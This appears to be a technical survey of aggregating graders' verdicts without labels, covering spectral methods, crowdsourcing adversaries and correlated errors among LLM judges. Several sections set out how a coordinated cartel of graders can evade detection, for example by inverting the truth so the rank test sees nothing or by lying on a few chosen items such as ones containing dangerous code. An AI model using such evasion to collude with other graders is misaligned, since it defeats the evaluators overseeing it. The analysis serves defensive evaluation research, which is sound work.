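The formula for two members is exact if the share of items the target passes equals either the share the truth passes or the share the truth fails. Each case below meets one of these conditions.

A member's real informedness is cK. If members' errors were independent given the truth, the covariance of two members would contain c²K_iK_j. It contains K_iK_j instead, and the excess, (1−c²)K_iK_j, is the statistical sign of the coalition. This excess adds a second table of products to the covariance matrix, confined to the members, so the matrix has rank two unless c is 1 or −1. Parisi and colleagues prove the rank-two result in their Theorem 1 and conjecture that k independent cartels would produce rank k + 1.

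The size of the two eigenvalues depends on the strength of each group. Let H be 4P(1−P) times the sum of J² over the honest graders, and M the same factor times the sum of K² over the members. Then the eigenvalues are

½ [H + M ± √((H − M)² + 4c²HM)].

Suppose that half the items deserve to pass and that ten honest graders are each right on 70% of the items that deserve to pass and 70% of those that don't. Each has an informedness of 0.4, so H is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. Three coalition members match their target on 95% of items, so K is 0.9 and M is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. Because the strengths are sums of squares, one coalition member counts for as much as about five honest graders. The table shows the model's results for this panel with three different targets, assuming the evaluator has enough items to estimate the weights precisely.

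| Cartel's target | c | Eigenvalues | Weighted vote right | Majority vote right |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Unrelated to the truth | 0 | 2.43 and 1.60 | 50% | 83% |
| Exact opposite of the truth | −1 | 4.03 and 0 | 99.6% or 0.4% | 68% |
| The truth, except on 10 items in 1,000 | 0.98 | 3.99 and 0.04 | 98.8% | 98.0% |

### An unrelated target

When c is zero, the honest graders and the cartel members are uncorrelated, and the matrix splits into two separate blocks. The leading eigenvector belongs to the stronger block, here the cartel, and has zeros for everyone else. The method therefore rates the ten honest graders as guessers and reproduces the cartel's target on 99% of items. The resulting answers are unrelated to the truth and right on half the items. Reversing the sign would not help, because the reversed answers would also be right on half.

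Majority voting does much better in this case, with 83% of items right, because each member gets only one vote. The ten honest graders voting alone would get 90% right. Adding six more honest graders would bring H to 2.56 and align the leading eigenvector with the honest graders again.

Unlike inversion, this attack needs no skill at the task. An unrelated target can be any rule that all the members can apply, such as passing answers with an even number of words. Three members who followed it without error would together have a strength of 3, enough to outweigh eighteen honest graders like those in the example.

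The second eigenvalue is 1.6, far from zero, so an evaluator who examines it can see that something is wrong. But the covariances do not show which group to trust, because Lemma 2 has the same form if the two groups swap roles. The data fit equally well if the three are honest and the ten are a cartel. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) similarly concludes that when a panel of language models scores candidates, with no labels and no constraints on how the judges behave, the true ranking is generally unidentifiable.

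### The exact opposite of the truth

With c = −1, the covariance of an honest grader and a member contains −J_iK_j, and that of two members contains K_iK_j, which equals (−K_i)(−K_j). Every entry is again a number for its row times a number for its column, with J for each honest grader and −K for each member. The matrix therefore has rank one and its second eigenvalue is zero, so a test of rank does not detect the coalition. As with three graders, this is because inversion leaves conditional independence intact.

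Only the sign remains uncertain. In the example, ten graders are above chance and three below, so an evaluator who assumes that most graders beat chance chooses the correct sign. The weighted vote then reverses the coalition members' verdicts and gets 99.6% of items right, better than the ten honest graders could do without them. A small inverting coalition therefore helps this evaluator, though it would lower a plain majority vote to 68%. If the coalition is large or strong enough to make the tie-breaking rule choose the wrong sign, under the conditions set out for three graders, the same method gets 0.4% right.

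### The truth, except on chosen items

A cartel can also report honestly on almost every item. Suppose its target differs from the truth on only ten items in a thousand, five for each of the two correct verdicts. Then c is 0.98 and each member's informedness is 0.88, more than twice that of an honest grader. The method ranks the three members at the top, which is correct because they are the most accurate graders in the panel.

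The weighted vote is wrong on about eight of the ten chosen items and about four of the other 990. A majority vote would be wrong on about three of the chosen items and sixteen of the other 990. Weighting by accuracy therefore improves the evaluation as a whole but gives the cartel control of the chosen items. An evaluator who relied only on the top-ranked grader would get 95% of the chosen items wrong.

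An evaluation that is 98.8% accurate may be good enough if the ten items are ordinary homework answers, but not if they are the ten answers that contain dangerous code.

The second eigenvalue is 0.04, about 1% of the first. A coalition of this kind can shrink the second eigenvalue further by choosing fewer items, and neither choice of sign corrects the harm.

### The simulations

Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 graders marking 600 items, with each of the two verdicts correct for half the items. Honest graders' balanced accuracy (the average of a grader's accuracies on the two kinds of item) varied uniformly between 0.3 and 0.8, so some were worse than chance. Cartel members had a balanced accuracy of 0.7 against their target, which was unrelated to the truth. The main comparison covered 3,000 runs with no cartel and 3,000 with a cartel of 33. A separate series varied the cartel's size,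 with 500 runs at each size.

The most accurate grader had the largest eigenvector entry in absolute value in at least 80% of runs, and one of the five largest in more than 99%, both with and without the cartel of 33. The weighted vote was significantly more accurate than majority voting. With a cartel of 20, the weighted vote remained nearly perfect on average, while majority voting did much worse.

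The results of expectation–maximisation, the likelihood method of Dawid and Skene, depended on its starting point. Starting from the weighted vote, it gave small improvements or none. Starting from a majority vote, it was far from perfect against a cartel of 20, and against a cartel of 33 it sometimes settled on an inaccurate solution. All the methods failed when the cartel was large enough.

The formulas explain much of this pattern. Honest graders in the simulation have an average informedness of 0.1, while each coalition member has an informedness of 0.4 measured against the target. In a majority vote, 20 members therefore shift the result towards the target about as much as 80 honest graders shift it towards the truth, so the vote is close to a coin toss on items where the target and the truth differ.

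The weighted vote depends on squared informedness, which averages 0.093 for the honest graders and is 0.16 for cartel members. The 80 honest graders therefore have a total strength of about 7.5, against 3.2 for the 20 members. With 33 members, the totals are 6.3 and 5.3, and the cartel would outweigh the honest graders at roughly 37% of the panel.

That margin depends on how loosely the simulated members followed their target. Had they matched it 95% of the time, the cartel would have taken over with about 11 members in 100. Parisi and colleagues describe their method as robust to "small malicious groups", but the size of group it can withstand falls quickly as coordination improves. The reported runs used only an unrelated target, so they do not test a cartel that inverts the truth or lies about selected items.

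The simulated panels also only partly fit the assumption about the sign. In a panel of 100 graders with 33 cartel members, three-fifths of the honest graders, or about 40, beat chance on average. About 27 are below chance, and the cartel members are at chance. Graders who beat chance therefore outnumber those below it, but they do not make up more than half of the whole panel, which is the stricter condition that Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger later stated.

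### The rank test and its false alarms

A cartel with an unrelated target produces a large second eigenvalue, so an evaluator might treat a large second eigenvalue as evidence of a cartel. Parisi and colleagues also applied their method to 17 real datasets. The graders were 33 standard machine-learning algorithms, and there was no reason to suspect collusion among them.

In one group of datasets, most algorithms were barely better than chance and some were worse. The first two eigenvalues averaged 51.4% and 15.0% of the total, which Parisi and colleagues compare to the pattern a cartel produces. Weak graders share little real signal, so sampling noise and small overlaps in their errors make up more of the covariance. The weighted vote was still a useful starting point for expectation–maximisation, because it avoided the poor results that starting from a majority vote produced on three of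 the datasets.

The averages hide failures in both directions, as three of the datasets show. In each, every algorithm trained on its own 500 records, with no overlap.

| Task | Graders' errors | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whether a US area lies in the north, from census data | Roughly independent | 70.0% | 9.0% |
| Whether a New York share price will jump | Most graders near chance | 57.3% | 17.3% |
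| Whether listeners have tagged a song as a favourite | Many identical errors | 78.1% | 5.4% |

The share-price graders look most like a panel with a cartel, although they shared no training records. The song graders made many identical errors, yet their matrix looks closer to rank one than the census graders' does. A threshold on either eigenvalue that accepted the census panel and rejected the share-price panel would also accept the song panel, so it would raise a false alarm about weak graders and miss a real violation of independence.

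Graders built by different organisations can also fall into groups. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) examined a competition to detect DNA mutations, in which laboratories around the world supplied more than 100 classifiers. The organisers later released the correct answers for one of the datasets, which revealed that the classifiers' errors were strongly dependent within groups. Jaffe and colleagues model each group as imperfect copies of a hidden source, which they also call an unobserved teacher. A cartel's target plays the same mathematical role, so a group with a shared plan can have the same covariances as a group with a shared teacher.

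*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, and 0.56 among three leading models from different companies. The judges had no instructions to coordinate.

Jaffe and colleagues also offer a way to find the dependent groups without labels. For graders i and j, the evaluator takes two others, k and l, and computes

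q_ij q_kl − q_il q_kj.

This quantity is always zero in a rank-one matrix. The score for a pair adds up its size over all choices of k and l, and high-scoring pairs probably belong to the same group. On the DNA data, the scores identified much the same groups as the correct answers did. The theoretical guarantee assumes that every grader is better than chance, and the paper warns that high correlation between two independent graders suggests accuracy only if the two are "not both adversarial".

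For the panel of ten honest graders and three members, if i and j are members and k and l are honest, the quantity equals (1−c²)K_iK_jJ_kJ_l. With an unrelated target it is 0.13, which is large enough for the evaluator to detect the group with a thousand items. With an inverted target it is exactly zero, however many items the evaluator has. For the cartel that lies about ten items in a thousand it is 0.005, well below the standard error of about 0.02 for a single comparison over a thousand items. An evaluator with a hundred thousand items might be able to detect the cartel by combining many comparisons, but would still not know which items it had lied about.

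## Crowd workers who may answer in any way they like

In the cartel model, coalition members depart from their shared target independently. Researchers who study paid crowd labelling often make weaker assumptions. They divide workers into honest ones, who follow a stated model of error, and adversaries, who may answer in any way they like and may cooperate. The evaluator does not know which workers belong to which group.

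### Two worlds with the same answers

Suppose ten workers each mark the same 1,000 items, of which 600 deserve to pass. Workers 1 to 5 are honest, and each correctly marks 80% of the items that deserve to pass and 80% of those that deserve to fail. Workers 6 to 10 know the answers equally well but report what an honest worker would report if the answer key were reversed. In a second scenario, the reversed key is the true one, workers 6 to 10 are honest, and workers 1 to 5 are the ones who report as if the key were reversed.

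| | First world | Second world |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items that deserve to pass | 600 | 400 |
| Accuracy of workers 1 to 5 | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy of workers 6 to 10 | 20% | 80% |

Any set of answers is exactly as likely in one world as in the other. An algorithm that receives only the answers therefore produces the same labels in both. If it gets 95% of items right in one world, it gets 5% right in the other.

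This is the mirror solution, and neither tie-breaking rule can resolve it, because five workers are above chance, five are below, and their informedness adds up to zero. The sum is zero only if the adversaries know the answers as well as the honest workers do. If workers 6 to 10 knew the right answer only 65% of the time, their reversed reports would be right on 35% of items. Average accuracy would then be 57.5% in the first world and 42.5% in the second, and an evaluator who assumed that it exceeds one half would choose correctly. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) includes this dependence in its model of a worker. In that model, anyone who faces a task beyond their skill answers at random, whatever their intention, so adversaries can mislead only on tasks they could have solved.

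The argument also holds only if the evaluator has no outside information. Knowing that one particular worker is honest, or that most items deserve to pass, would be enough to tell whether the ratings had been reversed. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) shows that an evaluator who judges a few items personally does not even need most workers to be reliable.

Some of that outside information does not help with a subtler pair of worlds. Take two keys that agree on 80% of items and have the same share of passes. Five workers follow the first key and five follow the second, each matching their own key on 90% of items and making errors independently. If the first key is true, its followers are 90% accurate and the others are 74% accurate. If the second key is true, these accuracies are swapped. Every worker beats chance in both worlds and the share of passes is the same, yet the answers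 cannot show which key is right on the disputed 20% of items. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) proves that such pairs exist when exactly half the workers follow the standard error model. The adversaries in this version only need a second key that they can follow as closely as honest workers follow the truth, so they do not need to know every answer.

Even when most of the crowd is honest, the labels on particular items can fit two opposite answer keys equally well. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) considers adversaries who can see the honest answers. If the same five honest workers label a batch of 100 items, five adversaries can join that batch and each give the opposite of one honest worker's answers. The paper proves that for some answer key, any algorithm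 that ignores the names of workers and items then gets at least 50 of the 100 wrong, even if thousands of honest workers are labeling other items. When honest workers instead label items in random combinations, five to an item, the corresponding minimum for five adversaries is about one wrong item.

### An average accuracy above one half

The mildest way to rule out the reversed world is to assume that workers' accuracy averages more than one half, as Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) do in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. They note that a crowd could otherwise be wrong every time, and "there is no way we can correct for this". They also justify the assumption by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. That definition may work for deciding which pictures suit children, but it would make an evaluation of code or medical advice circular.

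Their workers are strangers who complete one batch and may never return, so the evaluator cannot build up a pool of trusted people. Each item goes to several workers. The algorithm compares each worker's answers with other people's answers to the same items, and uses the result to weight that worker's answers elsewhere in the batch. It repeats this until the weights are good enough. To bring the error rate down to ε, each item needs a number of answers proportional to

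(1/q) × log(1/ε),

where q is the average of the workers' squared informedness. No other scheme can improve on this by more than a constant factor, including one that decides who gets which item as the answers come in.

Because q squares informedness, a worker who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right. If 20% of workers are always right and the rest guess, q is 0.2. If 60% are always right and 40% are always wrong, q is 1, and the evaluator needs roughly a fifth as many answers per item. Consistent liars therefore reduce the number of answers needed compared with guessers, as long as they don't pull the workers' average accuracy below one half.

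Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, show how sharp that boundary is. They analyse a version of the Dawid–Skene method for workers who are equally accurate on both labels. If the prevalence is not too close to one half, the estimated labels come very close either to the true key or to its exact reverse, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows. To guarantee the true key, they require the average accuracy of n workers on m items to exceed

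½ + 2√(log m / (nm)).

For 20 workers and 10,000 items, that is 51.4%. A drop in average accuracy from 52% to 48% could therefore turn almost perfect labels into almost entirely wrong ones.

Both guarantees assume that workers err independently, so neither covers adversaries who coordinate. According to Jagabathula and colleagues, later work by Karger's group allows for collusion, but only by a small constant share of the workers and only when items are assigned in particular ways.

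### One known good worker

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) replaces the assumption about the crowd with the assumption that the evaluator can identify one rater who is right more than half the time. The evaluator doesn't need to know exactly how accurate that rater is. The paper's motivating example is website moderation, where readers vote on comments and some readers are trolls.

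The algorithm scores each pair of items by the number of raters who gave both the same rating minus the number who gave them different ratings. A rater who can tell good from bad tends to rate two good items the same, and so does a rater who always reports the opposite. The expected score is therefore κ for two items of the same quality and −κ for two of different quality, where κ is the sum of the raters' squared informedness. The leading eigenvector of the table of scores sorts the items into two groups, and the known rater's votes show which group is good.

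The known rater doesn't need to be very accurate. If the items were sorted correctly, someone who is right on 60% of items would pick the correct group with a probability of about 97% after 100 items. It also doesn't matter how many of the other raters invert their answers independently. Nine inverting raters and one known honest rater would sort the items as well as ten honest raters.

Coordinated raters are harder to deal with because they can affect the sorting. A large enough group can determine the leading eigenvector, as a cartel with an unrelated target does. The known rater can then only decide which side to call good. Ghosh and colleagues therefore claim robustness only to a small constant share of fake accounts.

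### Penalties for disagreement

Jagabathula and colleagues penalize each worker for conflicts with other workers instead of estimating accuracies. They assume that most workers are honest and treat those with the highest penalties as adversaries. For each item that received both verdicts, their simpler algorithm, the soft penalty, splits one point among the workers who passed it and another among those who failed it. If five workers pass an item and one fails it, the five get a fifth of a point each and the one gets a full point. Each worker's score is their average penalty over the disputed items they judged. If a large enough majority of workers are honest, the soft penalty identifies those who pass every item without looking at it.

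A few adversaries who label many items can outweigh a much larger number of honest workers. Suppose 1,000 perfectly accurate workers each label five of 1,000 items, so that every item gets five correct answers, and six adversaries label every item wrongly. The adversaries make up 0.6% of the workers, but they outvote the honest workers six to five on every item. Majority voting therefore gets every item wrong, and so does expectation–maximisation if it starts from the majority vote. The soft penalty rates the adversaries as more trustworthy than the honest workers.

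| | Honest worker | Adversary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items labelled | 5 | 1,000 |
| Soft penalty | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Hard penalty | 1 | about 167 |

The hard penalty in the last row gives a whole point to one worker on each side of every dispute, choosing workers so that the points are spread as evenly as possible. A thousand points are shared among a thousand people on the honest side, but among only six on the adversaries' side. To label an item, the algorithm accepts the answer of whichever of the two workers penalized for it has the lower total. In this example, it labels every item correctly.

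The guarantee limits the damage however the adversaries behave, even if they act on the honest workers' answers. In this example, six adversaries could corrupt at most 12 items. An attacker would have to create about a thousand identities to keep each adversary's penalty as low as an honest worker's, which would make the crowd half hostile again. The bound is much weaker when honest workers make mistakes, rising to 112 items or more if one in ten of them does. It also covers only honest workers who are either perfectly reliable or unreliable, because Jagabathula and colleagues could not extend the proof to workers who are each right with some fixed probability.

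On five real crowdsourcing datasets, removing up to ten workers with high penalties improved the accuracy of six standard methods by 9.8% on average. Nobody had planted adversaries in that data, so the gain suggests that ordinary paid workers depart from the usual error models.

### Almost half the crowd

Kleindessner and Awasthi allow nearly half the workers to collude perfectly. The rest must follow the one-coin model, in which a worker has the same chance of error on every item, whatever its correct label. If workers j and k have error rates e_j and e_k, the probability that they agree is

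1 − e_j − e_k + 2e_j e_k + 2c_jk,

where c_jk is the covariance of their chances of error across items. It is positive if the same items trip up both workers. Ten workers give 45 agreement rates but 55 unknowns, so the equations alone are not enough.

Under the one-coin assumption, an honest worker's chance of error never changes, so their covariance with every other worker is zero, even when the other worker is an adversary. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that only one solution gives at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers both zero covariances and error rates below one half. To find it, the algorithm assumes that three workers are honest and derives everyone else's error rates and covariances. It repeats this for other trios and keeps the solution that best fits these conditions. A random trio is entirely honest at least one time in eight, so 35 random trios include an honest one with 99% probability.

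The guarantee is exact with unlimited data but improves slowly as data is added. The bound on the error in a worker's estimated accuracy is proportional to the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates. Halving the bound requires agreement rates 16 times as precise, and hence 256 times as many items. The requirement for two extra honest workers also matters in small panels, and panels of AI judges often have only a handful of members. The condition allows 48 adversaries among 100 workers, three among ten, one among seven and none among five.

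These results work best when most workers have labelled many of the same items. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) addresses crowds in which many pairs of workers have no items in common. For one-coin workers and two labels, each known entry of the covariance table, suitably scaled, is again the product of two workers' informedness. If the evaluator knew one worker's informedness, dividing the entry by it would give the other's. Each colleague therefore provides one estimate of a worker's informedness, but the estimates from adversaries can be very wrong. The algorithm, M-MSR, discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats the process until the values settle. It uses absolute values and assigns the signs afterwards, so the filtering alone does not distinguish a good worker from an inverting one.

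Recovery depends on which workers share items. Suppose that, among the workers who share items with any given worker, at most F are adversaries. Recovery is then certain if and only if, for any two non-overlapping groups of workers, at least one group contains someone who shares items with 2F + 1 or more workers outside that group. If all n workers share items with each other, each half of the crowd has only n/2 workers outside it, so F must be less than a quarter of the crowd. If items are assigned sparsely and at random, the share of adversaries that can be tolerated with a guarantee is about 1/(2 log log n), which falls very slowly as the crowd grows. Ma and Olshevsky calculate that it would still be 16% for a crowd of ten billion.

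### Separating the groups by their agreement rates

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) return from the one-coin model to the full Dawid–Skene model in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*. Their method uses only second-order moments, which are statistics about pairs of workers.

Each honest worker corresponds to a list of numbers. With two labels, the list has four entries:

√P · x, √P · (1−x), √(1−P) · y, √(1−P) · (1−y),

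where P, x and y are again the prevalence and the worker's two accuracies. To get the probability that two honest workers agree, one multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For graders A and B in the thousand-item example, this gives 0.6 × (0.9×0.8 + 0.1×0.2) + 0.4 × (0.8×0.7 + 0.2×0.3) = 0.692. The table in that example indeed has 456 items that both passed and 236 that both failed.

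With K labels, the list has K² entries. An honest worker's agreement rates with all the other workers are therefore a mixture of at most K² fixed patterns, however large the crowd is. This includes the worker's agreement rates with adversaries, provided the adversaries look only at the items and not at the honest workers' answers. The adversaries' agreement rates with each other can be anything.

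Suppose every honest worker is right on 80% of items, and a few adversaries all copy the same answer key, which passes half the items and is unrelated to the truth. Two honest workers then agree on 68% of items, an honest worker and an adversary on 50%, and two adversaries on 100%. In the table of agreement rates, an adversary's row (50% with honest workers, 100% with other adversaries) is therefore not a multiple of an honest worker's row (68% and 50%).

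The algorithm has five steps:

1. It computes the share of items on which each pair of workers agrees.
2. It splits this table into a part with few underlying patterns and a part with isolated exceptions. The diagonal belongs with the exceptions, because all workers agree with themselves on every item. This step also fills in pairs who shared no items.
3. It expresses each worker's column as a mixture of a few other workers' columns. Honest columns should mostly draw on other honest columns, so the algorithm links workers who help to explain each other and divides them into two clusters.
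4. It decides which cluster is honest. The evaluator may assume that the larger one is, or may name one trusted worker and accept that worker's cluster.
5. It merges the suspected adversaries' answers into those of one artificial worker, adds that worker to the honest cluster and runs expectation–maximisation on the result.

The last step makes thirty colluding workers count as one. If that one is consistently wrong, the final estimate can still use its answers.

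The method needs more than K² honest workers, where K is the number of labels, and they must do better than chance and err independently. With 60 workers and three labels, at least ten must be honest, so in principle the method could cope with 50 adversaries if the evaluator names one trusted worker. If the evaluator instead assumes that most workers are honest, it can cope with fewer than 30. Neither figure is a proven breakdown point, because Traganitis and Giannakis leave the theoretical analysis to future work and do not prove that the clusters will be right.

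The clustering cannot separate honest workers from workers who independently invert their answers. An inverting worker's list has the same form as an honest worker's, with x and 1−x exchanged and y and 1−y exchanged, so the agreement rates follow the same patterns. If inverting workers are in the majority, expectation–maximisation, which starts from the majority vote in the published tests, will tend to settle on the mirror solution. The trusted worker does not prevent this, because the algorithm uses that worker only to choose a cluster. An evaluator could fix the problem by also checking the final labels against the trusted worker's answers, as Ghosh and colleagues do.

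The clustering can also fail when graders are honest but make the same mistakes. Language models with errors as strongly correlated as those Hossain and colleagues measured would disrupt the pattern expected of honest graders, much as a coalition would.

### How accuracy falls as adversaries multiply

Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on a simulated crowd of 60 workers, 5,000 items and three labels, with each worker answering about a fifth of the items. The adversaries colluded by all giving the same wrong answer on a random half of the items, and they answered the rest truthfully. As their share of the crowd grew, the accuracy of ordinary expectation–maximisation dropped quickly to 50%, which would be expected if it followed the adversaries completely, since they lied about half the items. Majority voting and M-MSR declined more gradually until about half the crowd was adversarial.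 The clustering method did better than either over that range, and the version with one trusted worker stayed ahead for most larger shares.

A second kind of adversary also made ordinary, independent mistakes on the items it wasn't lying about, so it looked more like an honest worker. Expectation–maximisation worked well until adversaries were about 20% of the crowd, then became the least accurate method. The clustering method remained accurate overall, but when 30% of workers were adversaries who lied about only a small share of items, it put everyone in one cluster and failed to detect them. This is a serious weakness if a coalition cares about only a few items.

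Results were similar on six real crowdsourcing datasets with planted adversaries. The methods with no defence lost accuracy after very few adversaries joined, while M-MSR outperformed them until about half the workers were adversarial. The clustering method usually did best, although its accuracy dipped on some datasets when only 10% of the workers were adversaries, perhaps because clustering handles groups of very unequal size poorly.

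In their own tests, Ma and Olshevsky replaced randomly chosen workers with adversaries in 17 public datasets and compared M-MSR with twelve other methods. M-MSR was the best on 16 of the datasets. On five of the larger ones, it was the only method that could handle having about half the workers corrupted. That is far more corruption than the guarantee covers, probably because the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible placement of adversaries and the experiment placed them at random. The protection comes with some loss of accuracy, since other methods did better on some of the original datasets, with no adversaries added.

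*Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) simulated a crowd whose adversaries answered independently, without colluding. The crowd had 40 normal workers with an average accuracy of 60%, five experts averaging 85%, and between zero and 40 adversaries averaging 15%. The experts were identified to the system, which could consult them at five times the price of a normal worker when the other answers were inconclusive.

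Two of the five methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up around 35% of the pool, or about 24 people. One was a form of expectation–maximisation, and the other was a Bayesian method that updates less on answers whose correctness is uncertain. Both methods' results became much more erratic from run to run as adversaries joined. The worst method weighted each vote by how often the worker had previously agreed with the consensus. Its accuracy fell below that of a plain majority vote when adversaries reached around 30% of the pool, or about 19 people.

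Adding up the workers' informedness explains roughly where the consensus starts to fail. The normal workers contribute 40 × 0.2 = 8 and the experts 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, while each adversary subtracts 0.7. Ignoring differences in question difficulty, the total reaches zero with about 16 adversaries, or 27% of the pool, even if every expert votes. With more adversaries than that, the consensus is more often wrong than right, and a system that rewards agreement with it gives more weight to the adversaries and less to everyone else. The two better methods can treat a usually wrong worker's answer as evidence for the opposite answer, and they can also rely on the known experts. Their tolerance of 35% therefore applies to independent liars in a crowd with some trusted members. The simulation did not include a coalition of the same size.

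## Language-model graders that err together or coordinate

Crowdsourcing methods allow for almost any behavior by adversaries, but they assume that honest workers make unrelated mistakes. Strangers who label pictures may come close to meeting that assumption. Language models learn from overlapping text, and companies train them in similar ways, so a panel of models can violate the assumption even without an adversary.

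### Mistakes that different models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% of the time on the smaller one. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% on the larger leaderboard and 33% on the smaller. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has stated any connection between the models. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar mistakes. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and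 colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

With pass/fail verdicts, two graders who are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that covers both cases:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

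Chance agreement is the rate at which two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Graders A and B in the thousand-item example agree on 69.2% of items and would agree on 68.7% by chance, which gives a CAPA of about 0.015. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups.

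Shared mistakes also distort the marks that models give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the relationship held after they controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen without favouritism. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will pass the wrong answer. Each of their judges therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, and underrated more accurate ones because it failed correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

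*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are not comparable with the others because the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

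Choosing graders from different model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open-weight models from five families. If two graders accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂)).

If each of two graders accepts 15% of false claims, both accept 6.8% of them when their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 5.6% when it is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Reducing each grader's error rate from 15% to 10% would help more than pairing across families, lowering the share both accept to 4.2% even at a correlation of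 0.36. In their measurements, pairing across families reduced the share of false claims both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, but increased it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Gorbett and colleagues also gave the models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. A grader that accepts both claims must have made a mistake. A grader that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is still consistent, and if two graders both do this, their verdicts alone can't distinguish them from two correct graders. An inverting grader that knew the right answers would accept the false claim and reject the true one in every pair.

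### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) converts the correlations between graders' errors into an effective number of independent votes. The graders were nine language models from seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli used their majority label as the answer key.

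For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors across 1,000 items. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k−1)φ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household or street give a pollster less information than the same number of people chosen separately. It gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. For the main dataset, MNLI, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The table includes two related reasoning datasets and RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two answers.

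| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel majority correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The last column shows how little the other eight judges add to the best single judge. Replacing the panel with that judge would not be easy, because an evaluator would need an answer key to identify it.

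Adding judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the effective number of votes above 1/φ, which is about 2.6 for MNLI. Five judges provide 1.96 effective votes, or 90% of what nine provide. Some judges made the panel less accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 percentage points. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. The same formula gives about 3.5 effective votes for the ten judges that Hossain and colleagues studied, and 1.4 for their three leading models.

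All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. The Dawid–Skene model did not correct these shared errors. It got 70.7% of the MNLI items right, slightly fewer than a plain majority vote, and its largest gain on any dataset was 0.8 percentage points.

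Some of the correlation comes from items that are hard for everyone. To account for this, Kohli simulated judges who err independently but do worse on items that divided the human labellers. A panel of such judges would have got about 94% of MNLI right, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains only a small part of the shortfall. Human disagreement may not capture everything that makes an item hard for a language model, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the actual panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

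The formula can be badly misleading if some judges invert their verdicts. When there are two possible verdicts, a judge that inverts reverses the sign of its error correlation with every judge that doesn't. Suppose every pair in a panel of nine has a correlation of 0.391, and three judges then start to invert. Half of the 36 pairs now have a correlation of −0.391, so the average is zero and the formula gives nine effective votes. Kohli's second method, which divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, would still give 2.18, because inversion doesn't change the eigenvalues.

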